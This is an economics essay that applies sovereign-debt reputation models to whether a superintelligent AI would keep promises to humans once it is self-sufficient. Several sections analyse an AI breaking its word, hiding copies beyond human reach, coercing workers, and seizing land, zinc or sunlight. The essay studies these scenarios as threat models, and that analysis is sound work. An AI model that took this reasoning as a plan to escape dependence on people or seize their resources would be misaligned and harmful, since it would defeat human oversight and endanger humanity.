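They conceded that the assets on sale might not match every shock. In that case they make a weaker claim than the theorem, which is that reputation can support only a little debt if the match is close. How close it has to be depends on the remaining risks and how much the country minds them, so the debtor's preferences matter again. Bloise and colleagues report that Auclert and Rognlie later proved a version of the theorem for a country that can trade only a riskless bond, both before and after default, at a constant positive interest rate. So a country that borrowed through plain loans doesn't need elaborate insurance to replace them.

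Some economists had tried to defend the reputation argument by assuming that a country can buy foreign machinery only with new loans, even if it has plenty of foreign currency. Repaying an old loan would then be worthwhile because it would let the country borrow the money it needs for machinery. Bulow and Rogoff objected that a lender who can stop a country from spending its own money is interfering with its trade, which amounts to a sanction.

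The first theorem doesn't apply directly when the country knows something that investors don't. Suppose investors can see its output but not how much it has invested. After a default, they might suspect that it has neglected its farms and factories and will soon produce less. Insurers would then expect to pay out more often and would charge more, so default would be costly even if nobody meant to punish it. The country might still be better off than if it had repaid, especially if its debt was large, but that depends on what insurers would come to believe. The standard theory puts almost no restrictions on beliefs after an event that nobody expected, so it allows many outcomes. Bulow and Rogoff conjectured that their argument would survive but left the proof to later research. They doubted that such hidden information mattered much for loans to poor countries, since a government probably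 knows little more than its main lenders about economy-wide shocks.

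## Would a self-sufficient superintelligence lose anything by breaking its word to humans?

Bulow and Rogoff's proof assumes a debtor that always wants more and can store value without anyone having to trust it. A superintelligence might fit that description better than any government, assuming it does not value keeping promises for its own sake. If it breaks its promise to humans, it keeps whatever it had agreed to hand over, such as land, energy or computing power. Leaving aside any other partners who might hear of the breach, the AI loses only if it cannot replace what humans were supplying on trust.

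Lenders supply a country with money in bad years, while humans supply an AI with more kinds of things, each of which has a possible replacement.

| What humans supply | What could replace it |
|---|---|
| Labour | Robots |
| Factories and chips | The AI's own industry, with spare parts in stock |
| Energy | Its own power stations, fuel and batteries |
| Legal permission | Defences strong enough to make permission unnecessary |
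| Information | Its own sensors, records and research |
| Being left running | Copies in places that humans cannot reach |

The right-hand column is what saving would mean for an AI.

Humans could supply much of the left-hand column without giving any credit. A power company that sells an AI electricity for payment in advance doesn't have to trust it, but a laboratory that leaves an AI running because it has promised to behave well later does. If the AI broke its promise and humans only stopped accepting new promises from it, it could still buy labour and chips with cash, just as a country that has defaulted can still buy insurance. So the theorem can apply even to an AI that needs humans, as long as they keep selling to it and it can pay.

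Humans might instead refuse to deal with the AI on any terms. The threat of such a sanction can make the AI keep a promise only if the sanction would harm it more than keeping the promise would. Once the AI is self-sufficient, it no longer needs anyone's trust, and a boycott no longer hurts it.

### Why a power station is safer than a bank deposit

Suppose an AI's solar panels yield 120 units of energy in summer and 80 in winter. Like the country with uneven harvests in the earlier example, it borrows to get through the lean season: humans lend it 20 units each winter, and it returns 21 each summer. If the AI breaks its promise, it can store the 21 units in batteries instead. It could lose up to about 4.8 per cent of the stored energy and still have 20 units in winter. With worse batteries it would have less than that, so it might still have reason to keep its promise. But an AI with its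 own factories could also build more panels until it had enough energy in winter without borrowing.

A country's savings abroad are safe only to the extent that courts make banks and insurers pay. If its bank sided with the creditors, the country would have given up borrowing for nothing. A power station that an AI runs and defends by itself doesn't depend on anyone's promise, so the AI needs no court to protect it from being cheated.

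It may also earn far more than a deposit. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. The calculation uses the US government's tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Using only that year's production methods, a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Money in a bank at 5 per cent takes about 14 years to double. The automated economy would also need nothing from the part of the economy that humans still ran.

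An AI population would still have to repair and replace its hardware as it wore out, and it might have to protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Copies in many places would insure it against local accidents, but a storm that hit everywhere at once, or a design fault that all the copies shared, would be harder to insure against. Humans could help in those cases only if they had something that survived when the AI's equipment did not.

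### What AI still needs people for

No AI system today is close to being self-sufficient. The test in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) is whether AI systems could survive and keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to run the power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house the chips. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the capabilities for this.

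Chips are one of the clearest cases of dependence. Many AI companies design their own but rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. In June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A month later, Nvidia and other AI chipmakers still couldn't get enough capacity on TSMC's most advanced production lines or in packaging, the stage that assembles finished chips into usable parts, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026).

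Data centres also need people to wire them. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reported that a shortage of skilled workers could slow the construction of data centres even though there was plenty of money for it. In Abilene, Texas, a local electrician said that one electrical firm had lost 42 electricians in a single day, and estimated that data centres paid at least three times as much as local subcontractors. The Chinese newspaper 金融时报 reported this in *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (2026). It also cited a trade association's estimate that the American construction industry as a whole needs 349,000 more workers this year, mostly to replace people who retire. Data centres depend on local permission too. The same article reported that several places added restrictions on new ones in local votes held alongside the US midterm elections.

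Electricity would remain a constraint for some time even if AI could do every job. In Binder's model of such an AI arriving now, power generation takes about four years to double, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand. The world also has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more. For a while, human workers might even crowd into factories.

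In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. Lee agreed, though nobody has counted. They disagree much more about how quickly the number will fall. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra's even-odds date for full self-sufficiency is less than 10 years away, while Lee's is about 50 years away. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening.

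Part of their disagreement is about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that they mainly lack good enough brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also a long way off, because human hands are extraordinarily sensitive and human bodies can work for decades. A robot that goes back to the factory every week for repairs is a poor replacement for a human worker. Binder is closer to Cotra, pointing out that people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled physical work since the 1940s, so a machine under competent control can do such work.

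Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to run chip factories without people. If everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI on those tasks, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Both points seem right, but they lead to very different dates for when AI could do without human workers.

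Even an AI that needs human workers may not need their consent. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects a stage in which AI directs human labour before autonomous robot factories take over, because directing people requires better thinking but no new machines. Lee can imagine people with cameras and earpieces carrying out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes they would refuse. A refusal could seriously threaten an AI that needs tens of millions of workers, but Cotra notes that an AI that needs only a few thousand might manage with people it had coerced or who had willingly joined it.

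### When the need for humans has an end date

The largest promise that the threat of a boycott can enforce shrinks as an AI's dependence on humans nears its end. If a boycott would deprive the AI of 1 unit of value a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the limit depends on how many years of dependence remain.

| Years of dependence left | Most that humans could collect, in present value |
|---|---|
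| No end | 21 |
| 20 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 |

The AI's side of the bargain also has to fall due while it still depends on humans. A promise to do something afterwards is worthless even when the AI makes it, however badly it needs humans at the time. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a bargain of this kind, in which the AI's side falls due only after it has stopped needing humans. Humans would do better to ask for something they can collect before then, such as research results that they can check.

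In practice nobody knows when the AI will become self-sufficient. An uncertain date undermines its promises less than a known one, because on any given day the AI may still need humans tomorrow. As a rough model, suppose the AI has the same chance of becoming self-sufficient every year. An even chance within 10 years, which is slightly more cautious than Cotra's forecast, would lower the limit from 21 to about 9. An even chance within 50 years would lower it only to about 16, and Lee, who thinks the first 20 years are fairly safe, should put the limit higher. So people who disagree about how soon robots will make AI self-sufficient should also disagree about how much a dependent AI's promise is worth.

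The AI can also influence when it becomes self-sufficient. Whatever humans lend it, whether computing power, robots or freedom to act, is likely to bring that date closer. Competition among humans also brings it closer, since Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own operations. Cotra also expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are still irreplaceable, so humans might keep relying on a threat that no longer works.

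### Thompson's superintelligence and its supply of zinc

Thompson puts the superintelligence that wants human zinc in four settings, each worse for humans than the last.

In the mildest case, humans can still punish the AI. It chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can accept the loss or pay to take the zinc back and punish the AI, for instance by capping its electricity or keeping a bond it had posted. They will punish it only if that costs them less than the theft did. The AI foresees this, so it buys when the threat is credible and steals when it isn't. Humans may therefore put up with small thefts, as societies put up with some crime.

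Next, Thompson supposes that the AI can evade or undo any punishment, but that equally strong AIs control neighboring areas. Humans can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. A patient AI that fears losing this production can then choose to take only some of the zinc instead of all of it. This works only if the rival would take less, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent, and the AIs do not collude.

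The third setting, in which humans have nowhere to go, gave the condition δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. Here S is the AI's gain from taking everything now, s is its gain in each later period if it does so, and T is the moderate amount it could take every period instead. Thompson calls taking the moderate amount taxing, and borrows from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in what the subjects produce.

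The AI never pays for zinc in this setting, because it can take the zinc as tax. If it had promised humans a fair price, it would break that promise, even in the version where humans do relatively well. But Thompson suggests that the AI might commit to a fixed tax rate or a cap on its share, since humans would produce more if they could rely on the limit. A reputation for keeping such limits would then be useful to the AI, but only as long as it wanted the extra zinc.

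In the last setting, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. Humans produce only enough to live on, so that there is little to steal, and produce more only if the AI pays in advance. They then deliver what they owe because the AI could take their remaining goods if they didn't. Let E be what the AI gains from trade and I what it gains by ignoring humans and doing something else. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least I/E. For example, if E were 5 and I were 4, a factor of 0.8 would be enough. If the AI gains at least as much by ignoring humans as by trading, it won't pay at any discount factor below 1.

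Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. So when humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, only its patience can protect them. But patience helps only if the AI would lose something later by stealing now. We can check when it would by using the condition from the third setting. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

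| Situation | S | T | s | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI mainly wants what humans produce | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 or more |
| Humans also occupy valuable resources | 1000 | 6 | 2 | About 0.996 or more |
| The AI would use those resources better itself | 1000 | 6 | 8 | None is high enough |

In the top row, the AI gains 4 today by stealing and loses 4 in every later period, so moderate patience is enough to deter it. In the middle row, it loses the same amount later but gains 994 today, so only an extremely patient AI would hold back. In the bottom row, it gains 994 today and another 2 in every later period. Patience cannot protect humans there, because a more patient AI cares more about those later gains.

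Thompson assumes that T is larger than s, which excludes the bottom row. That is reasonable when s is whatever the AI can still extract from discouraged humans. If the AI replaces them with its own machines, s becomes what the machines produce. Land and sunlight stay useful year after year, so an AI that seized them would probably be in the bottom row rather than the middle row, where it collects one large windfall.

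The model also leaves out investment. If the AI could double its resources every year, as in Binder's estimate, one unit seized today would become two next year. However patient it was, it would value a unit next year at only half a unit today, unless human production also doubled every year. A factor of 0.5 barely meets the condition in the top row and falls far short of the one in the middle row. Thompson is probably right that a system without a natural lifespan would be patient, but even a patient AI could want resources quickly if it had very good ways to invest them.

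Governments offer a partial precedent. Binder observes that they have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep them accountable. Rulers who live on oil revenue can ignore their people, and often do. A fully automated economy could put every government in that position, and a self-sufficient AI would be in it from the start.

In a brief comment, Thompson says that an AI that did not rely on human inputs "would have little reason to steal", but might still do enormous harm as a side effect of pursuing its goals, for example through pollution. Humans might then be able to pay it to stop, if the terms were cheap enough to define and enforce. This suggestion follows the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people affected by a harm can sometimes bargain it away. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the harder humans would try to find a way to pay.

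Humans would not have to trust the AI if they paid it only after each year of restraint, but the difficulty is that they need something to pay with. They might be willing to give everything they own to avoid extinction, but that does not make any of it valuable to the AI, and an AI too strong to punish could take most of it anyway. An AI that needs nothing from humans may still have a reason to steal from them. If it wants to expand, it may want their land even if it has no use for their labor.

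### Could humans still be worth trading with?

A self-sufficient country may still gain from trade, and the same could be true of a self-sufficient AI, even one that does everything better than humans. The reason is comparative advantage. Each side gains by concentrating on the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage is smallest. Thompson uses this to explain why a superintelligence might leave zinc production to humans, since its processing power could be worth more in designing tiny machines or solving problems of interstellar engineering.

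Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives an example of comparative advantage before arguing that it will not protect humans. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, they can swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia then works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both save time even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

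The calculation assumes that Sylvania will go on existing. If Freedonia could save 2 hours of work by taking over Sylvania's farmland and using it, it would gain more than the 1 hour it gains from trade. Comparative advantage shows only that trading with Sylvania is better than leaving it alone, not that trading is better than getting rid of it. Yudkowsky mentions horses, which lost their work to cars and were not always worth the cost of their hay, and the Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

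A superintelligence would have to make the same comparison for everything humans use. Yudkowsky considers one that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its energy. Leaving a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth would mean giving up only about 0.000000045 per cent of that energy, which is like asking somebody with $170 billion for $77. But a billionaire does not pay $77 for something he doesn't want. To trade for the sunlight, humans would have to offer the AI something that it valued more and could not get for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could do more for the AI with that energy than it could do for itself.

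This does not settle the matter for every stage of an AI's growth. Soon after becoming self-sufficient, an AI might have few robots and plenty of empty desert to build on. Human labour could then be useful, and human land might not be worth fighting over. Taking things by force also uses up equipment and attention, which is one reason Thompson's AI sometimes ignores humans. But human workers will probably become less useful to the AI as it builds more robots. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could replace a worker paid $30 an hour and cover its cost in six weeks. Humans could work for less, but not for less than they need to stay alive. A fairly simple robot could then do a human miner's job, and the AI would not need to divert its best thinking from interstellar engineering to run it.

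Even if the AI gains from trade with humans, the threat of losing that trade gives it only a limited reason to keep its word. After breaking a promise, the AI could keep trading by paying in advance, so humans could penalise it only by refusing to trade at all. In the hotdog example, a complete boycott by Sylvania adds 1 hour to Freedonia's work for each missed trade. If they trade once a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the threat of a boycott could deter Freedonia from defaulting on a debt worth at most 21 hours of work, which is less than it now works in a single year. Sylvania would lose 5 hours for each missed trade, and any Sylvanian with hotdogs to spare would be tempted to break the boycott and sell them.

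## When can saving not replace access to credit?

In Bulow and Rogoff's argument, a country gains by defaulting because a deposit of 19.05 at 5 per cent interest grows to the 20 it needs a year later. But interest rates can be negative after inflation. If a bank pays 2 per cent while prices rise by 7, a deposit loses roughly 5 per cent of its buying power in a year. At a rate of −5 per cent, lenders provide 20 in each low year and collect only 19 in the following high year, while a defaulter who wants 20 in the low year has to deposit 21.05 the year before.

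| | High year | Low year |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 80 |
| Consumption if it repays the loan | 101 | 100 |
| Consumption if it defaults and deposits 21.05 | 98.95 | 100 |
| Consumption if it defaults and deposits 15.3 | 104.7 | 94.5 |

With logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95, a country that defaults does best by depositing 15.3. Compared with repaying, defaulting then raises its utility by 0.036 in each high year and lowers it by 0.056 in each low year. Discounted by one year, the loss is 0.054, which is still larger than the gain, so the country repays even though the only penalty for default is being refused new loans. Its decision again depends on its preferences, as it did when it could not save at all. With a discount factor below about 0.78, it would default even at this interest rate.

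### Interest at or below growth

At an interest rate of zero, the country would be equally well off borrowing 20 and repaying 20 or depositing 20 and withdrawing 20. It would do better to save if the rate were higher and to borrow if it were lower. If incomes and loans both grow by 3 per cent a year, the two options are equally good at a rate of 3 per cent. Reputation can therefore support loans when the interest rate is at or below the growth rate. Bulow and Rogoff excluded this case by assuming that W, the present value of all the country's income, is finite.

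Bulow and Rogoff studied one small country facing a world interest rate it could not affect. *Bubbles and Self‐Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2009) models a whole economy in which nobody can commit to repay and a defaulter loses only the ability to borrow. Savers there struggle to find borrowers they can trust, so they have to accept a low return. The interest rate falls until borrowers are better off repaying.

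An earlier version, Hellwig and Lorenzoni's *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (2006), works through a case with two groups whose good and bad years alternate. Suppose one country has 120 whenever the other has 80, and both have a discount factor δ of 0.95. Without growth, the interest rate settles at zero, and the most that the two countries can owe, added together, is

(120δ − 80)/(1 + δ) = 17.4.

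Each country consumes about 102.6 in its high years and 97.4 in its low ones. The model determines the sum of the two countries' limits, 17.4, but not how it is divided between them. Consumption would be the same if each had a limit of 8.7 or if one had the whole 17.4 and the other had nothing.

At these limits a country can repay each loan with a new one of the same size for ever. At 5 per cent interest, such a chain of loans outgrew all the country's future income in about 96 years, but at zero interest it never grows. Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove that debt limits in their economy always let borrowers keep repaying old loans with new ones indefinitely, and that consumption is the same as in an economy where nobody can borrow and a government issues debt with no taxes behind it.

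Such government debt is a rational bubble, an asset that people buy for more than its future income is worth because they expect to resell it. Paper money is the usual example, useful as long as people expect others to accept it and worthless otherwise. Private loans have the same weakness. There is always another outcome in which nobody lends because nobody expects repayment, and others in which lenders gradually reduce their loans to nothing.

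Hellwig and Lorenzoni suggest that the United States may be a debtor with something to lose from expensive credit. It is the world's largest debtor and pays a low return on what it owes, an advantage that default would put at risk. They conclude that economists should treat the survival of sovereign debt as an empirical question. Whether reputation can sustain it depends on actual interest rates and debt limits, which their model does not estimate.

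But this kind of debt would be of little use to someone who wanted the borrower to give something up. Each lender gets its money back from the next, so lenders as a group never collect more than they put in. In the example at −5 per cent, they hand over 20 every two years and receive 19. According to Hellwig and Lorenzoni, a contract that required a net transfer of resources from some date onwards could not last. The bargain with a superintelligence requires such a transfer, from the AI to humans.

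### Could an AI's savings earn less than its growth?

None of these economists writes about AI, so the application to AI in this section is inference, not a published finding.

Fast growth alone would not put a superintelligence in the low-interest case, even though its economy could easily grow faster than 5 per cent a year. In Hellwig and Lorenzoni's example, income grows by itself, but an AI's industry would grow because the AI built more factories and power stations, which are also its savings. If its industry could double every year, as Binder estimates for a fully automated economy, the AI would have to save only 10 units to have 20 a year later, a return of about 100 per cent. If it consumed any of that return, its industry's growth rate would be lower than the rate of return.

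A debt that the AI rolled over at that rate would also double every year. After ten years it would be more than a thousand times as large, and human lenders with a slower economy could not keep refinancing it. Hellwig and Lorenzoni note that being able to invest in capital makes bubbles, and therefore self-enforcing debt, harder to sustain, except when something obstructs investment or the sale of capital. An AI might face such an obstacle for a while, for example if it had plenty of energy but no way to get more chips. Human credit could then be better than anything it could do with its surplus.

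Land raises a further difficulty. Suppose a solar farm produces a fixed share of all income for ever. If the interest rate were at or below the growth rate, that stream would have an infinite present value, so nobody could buy the farm at a finite price. If an AI can buy such a farm, or build one at a finite cost, the interest rate must therefore be above the growth rate. Bloise and colleagues use the general form of this argument, from earlier work by Manuel Santos and Michael Woodford, to show when Bulow and Rogoff's assumption holds across a whole economy.

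Growth has to stop eventually if resources are finite. Once an AI is using all the energy it can reach, it cannot save by building another power station, and the break-even return falls to zero. Fuel that keeps perfectly has a return of zero, so the AI would be indifferent between storing fuel and borrowing. Batteries that leak have a negative return, so borrowing might be better. But humans would need energy to lend in the AI's lean season without having stored it in leaky batteries. They might have it if they live in the other hemisphere, where it is summer, but an AI with solar panels in both hemispheres would not need to borrow from them.

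If the AI is using up a fixed stock of resources, the low-interest case is even harder to reach. If its income shrinks by 2 per cent a year, the break-even rate is −2 per cent. Even at zero interest, the AI's total future income is finite, and a debt that it rolled over without repaying would eventually exceed what was left.

### Risks that no asset covers

A country may also be unable to replace its loans because nobody sells the protection it needs. Suppose its income each year is 120 or 80 with equal probability, and only one contract is available. The contract costs nothing to sign, pays the country 20 if next year is bad and requires it to pay 20 if next year is good. A country that honours the contract consumes 100 every year. After a default, nobody will accept its promise to pay in good years, so it can't sign again, and there is no bank deposit or prepaid policy to use instead.

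If the country defaults in a good year, it gains ln(120/100) = 0.182 at once. In each later year it loses 0.020 on average, because its consumption again swings between 120 and 80. It keeps the contract if its discount factor is above about 0.90. The example follows one by Bloise and colleagues, in which income is 2 or 0. Their second example has two assets that allow some saving, and a country that minds small drops in consumption enough still repays.

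But gaps in the market are not enough to make reputation work. If nobody insures against failed harvests, the country lacks that insurance whether or not it defaults. It loses something by defaulting only if its old contracts gave it protection that it can't copy without owing money. This can happen if the country would have to hold a reserve for a long time before needing it, and the reserve would lose value in the meantime.

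Bloise and colleagues found a general test for whether the theorem holds. When the assets on sale don't cover every risk, their prices give a range of values for an uncertain income instead of a single value. The lowest value is the most debt that the country could be sure of being able to repay. The highest reflects what it might cost to provide for every contingency in advance. The theorem holds if even the highest value is finite and income in the very distant future adds almost nothing to it. In an economy without growth, an interest rate that always stays above some positive minimum is enough. If only the lowest value is finite, the country may find the reserves it would need after defaulting impossibly expensive, and may prefer to repay.

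*Sustainable debt* (Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis, 2021) applies this to interest rates that move above and below the growth rate. Suppose a country has a steady income of 100 and always owes 20, and each year a coin toss sets the rate on its next loan at 2 or −3 per cent. At 2 per cent, a promise to pay 20 next year brings in 19.61, so the country must add 0.39 from its income to pay what it owes now. At −3 per cent, the same promise brings in 20.62, which leaves 0.62 to spend after the country pays its debt.

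On average, the country gains 0.11 a year from being in debt. If it defaulted in a year with the 2 per cent rate, it would gain 0.39 once and lose that average gain in every later year, a loss worth about 2.15 at a discount factor of 0.95, so it repays. It would not save after a default, because its income is steady and it is too impatient to save at these rates.

The country here makes real payments. If it tried to cover every payment with a larger loan, its debt would grow by 2 per cent in each expensive year, and a long enough run of such years would take it past any limit. Lenders therefore value the debt for the payments they expect, which means it is not a bubble. This is a better defence of reputation than Hellwig and Lorenzoni's, but it depends on the country being unable to insure against changes in interest rates. Bloise and colleagues show that the country would default if it could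 buy such insurance at prices that kept the value of future income finite.

They argue that the necessary conditions are realistic. Safe interest rates in rich countries have historically moved above and below growth, and their condition can hold in a simple model with 2 per cent growth and the volatility of American consumption. But that evidence concerns safe rates, and a risky government usually pays lenders more. An AI would be in the same position only if the return on its savings might stay below its growth for long periods and it could not protect itself against that, which rules out an AI that is still doubling its industry every year.

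### What could only humans insure?

An AI's more plausible weakness is a rare disaster. Suppose it keeps 20 units of spare equipment in case of a solar storm, and the equipment loses 5 per cent of its value a year. The AI must replace 1 unit a year to maintain the stock, while a storm that comes once a century destroys only 0.2 units a year on average. Humans could offer a less wasteful backup if they had equipment in daily use that the storm would spare. But an AI that was still strong after the storm could take that equipment without having promised anything.

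If a fault disabled every copy of the AI at once, the AI could not take anything. It also could not buy insurance in advance, because no court would make humans switch it back on. It would have to rely on trust, and humans might be more willing to restart an AI that had kept its word.

The protection could be worth a lot. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of such a fault each year, and that the AI would lose its entire future without human help. A good reputation with humans would then be worth about a thousandth of that future every year, which at 5 per cent interest has a present value of about 2 per cent of everything the AI will ever have. If the chance were one in a million, the present value would be about 0.002 per cent. Both figures are far larger than the share of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth, so even a tiny risk could in principle justify leaving humans their sunlight.

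The calculation assumes that the AI has no cheaper substitute for humans, but it probably would. A simple machine, built to a different design and kept in a safe place, could store an old copy of the AI and start it if the other copies stopped responding. The AI would pay humans no more than such a machine would cost. Humans would be more useful than the machine only against faults that it might share with the AI, or that its designer had failed to imagine. A superintelligence might worry about those faults, but it is hard to say how much it would pay to protect itself against them.

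The AI would also have to believe that humans would help it. If every copy were disabled, humans could take back whatever it controlled. They might restart it if they expected to do better with it than without it, and its record of keeping promises would be some evidence that they would. A cautious government might still leave it off. If the AI expected that, its reputation would give it no insurance, however badly it might one day need help.

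### Banks that cannot commit either

Human lenders to an AI, and foreign banks that take a government's deposits, may be as free to break promises as the borrower is. Bulow and Rogoff assumed that courts force banks and insurers to pay what they owe. *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1998) drops that assumption. In its model, a country with an uncertain income deals with lenders whose income is steady, and all payments in either direction are voluntary.

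They begin with a single lender. If the country misses a payment, the lender stops paying it until the country makes a payment large enough to give the lender all the gains from resuming. The suspension may last only one year, but it leaves the country as badly off as permanent exclusion would. It is also a more believable penalty, because the lender profits from insisting on it and no alternative would make both sides better off. Permanent exclusion would hurt the lender too, so both sides would be tempted to call it off and resume lending.

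A country that defaults might try to manage without credit by depositing money with a second bank in good years and withdrawing it in bad ones. The second bank would return the money only if it expected to profit from the country later. But when the country next had to pay the second bank, the original lender could offer to resume dealing with it for a slightly smaller payment. The country would accept, leaving the second bank with a loss. The second bank would foresee this and keep the deposit, and the country, knowing that, would never make one. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheating the cheater". It requires no court, and the second bank does not have to care about the first one's losses.

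They calculate how patient the country has to be for loans to smooth its consumption. If its income varies by about 4 per cent, the average in Latin America in the 1980s, and its risk aversion is four times that of logarithmic utility, loans can smooth consumption partly when the discount factor is above 0.92 and completely when it is at least 0.96. They also mention medieval Maghribi traders in the Mediterranean, who used a similar punishment against members who cheated.

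Bulow and Rogoff wrote that their conclusion did not need banks to be bound by law, but Kletzer and Wright reply that the proof assumes they are. The reply seems right about the proof, since a prepaid policy is worth buying only if the insurer pays. It is less clear how well the reply describes actual governments, which can sue a bank in London or New York that refuses to return a deposit, though creditors may then try to seize the money. But Kletzer and Wright's model does predict the kind of debt governments mostly use, short loans that they renegotiate in bad times. If insurers could commit to paying and reputation were worthless, one might expect governments to buy far more prepaid insurance.

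The model also assumes that the good the parties exchange cannot be stored, so the country can save only by trusting somebody else, and that nobody can take anything by force. A self-sufficient superintelligence would violate both assumptions, since it could store its own energy and take back anything of its own that humans held.

An AI that still depends on humans might fit the model better. Its savings could be money in a bank, a contract for computing power or chips in somebody else's building, all of which humans control. If courts did not recognise its property, a bank could keep the money and a data centre the chips. An AI that had broken a promise might then have nowhere safe to save, while companies might keep serving one with a good reputation because they wanted its future business.

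Even a dependent AI could limit how much it had to entrust to others. It could pay for computing power an hour at a time, so that a dishonest supplier could steal only an hour's fee. It could also spend its earnings immediately on solar panels and robots. Humans could easily cheat it while they guarded those machines, but this would become much harder once the AI guarded them itself.

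## Could a broken promise to humans cost a superintelligence its other relationships?

A government that owes money to banks usually has other relationships, such as treaties, trade agreements and foreign companies running mines on its land. In Bulow and Rogoff's proof, none of these suffers when it defaults. Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, point out that the proof relies on two conditions. First, the government has only one relationship to protect, its debt. Second, it can save abroad at the market return even if it has defaulted. Kletzer and Wright dropped the second condition, while Kehoe and Cole drop only the first, so a government that defaults can still save abroad but may suffer losses in its other relationships.

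Breaking faith in one relationship can affect trust in others, which is called reputation spillover. Bulow and Rogoff had allowed that it might support some debt, and Kehoe and Cole set out to find the conditions under which it would. A reputation is general if it carries over from one kind of dealing to others, and partial if it doesn't.

Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, distinguish transient benefits from enduring ones. Bankers' trust brings only transient benefits to a country that can save. In the example with incomes of 120 and 80, the country needs a loan only for its first low year, since it can cover later ones by saving the 21 it owes instead of repaying it. By the time repayment is due, the country no longer needs the bankers' trust. An enduring benefit lasts as long as the relationship does, and savings can't replace it.

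Suppose foreign companies run mines that the country can't run itself, and the mines earn the country 3 a year. The government could seize the mines and gain 30 at once, but no foreign company would ever come back. At 5 per cent interest, 3 a year starting next year is worth 60 today, so the government doesn't seize them.

If the mining companies don't care about unpaid bank loans, the government can default on the 21 it owes the banks and keep its relationship with the companies. If they would leave after a default, it has to consider both relationships together. Since the companies would be leaving anyway, it would seize their mines on the same day. It would gain 21 from the banks and 30 from the mines, 51 in all, but lose 60. So it repays, even though it could save all the money it withheld if it defaulted.

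The mines could support a debt of up to 30, the difference between their value when running and their value when seized. If they brought in only 1.5 a year, they would be worth 30 either way and could support no debt. A relationship that a country is barely willing to keep for its own sake gives it no reason to repay a separate debt. But a country with many valuable relationships may have much more to lose than to gain by breaking them, and Kehoe and Cole conclude that spillover can support a large amount of borrowing.

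### Why would a mining company care about a bank?

The company loses nothing when a bank goes unpaid, and it has no wish to punish anyone on the bank's behalf. It will leave only if the default makes it worry about its own mine. Panizza and colleagues therefore group Kehoe and Cole's work with theories in which default does "collateral damage", rather than with theories in which creditors retaliate. The threat of the company leaving is easier to believe than many sanctions, because the company would be acting in its own interest.

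The company might worry because it doesn't know whether the government is honest or calculating. An honest government always keeps its word, and a calculating one keeps it only when doing so benefits it. If honest governments never default, a default proves that the government is calculating, while a repayment is much weaker evidence that it is honest. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the government is honest, and that a calculating government would repay three times in four. The chance that the government is honest rises to 25 per cent after a repayment and falls to zero after a default.

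Even then the company might stay. If a mine is worth 60 running and 30 seized, a calculating government has good reason to leave it alone, and a company that worked this out could ignore the default. But if the companies expect a calculating government to seize everything, they will leave. A government that expects them to leave has nothing to lose by seizing whatever is still there, so their fear is justified. Each outcome is consistent with the beliefs that lead to it, so which one happens depends on what the companies believe.

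So spillover supports debt only if partners treat a broken promise of one kind as evidence about promises of another kind. If a quarter of the mining income came from companies that thought this way, a default would cost the country 15, which is too little to make it repay 21. Aguiar and Amador list as an important question whether default changes what private investors believe about property rights in general.

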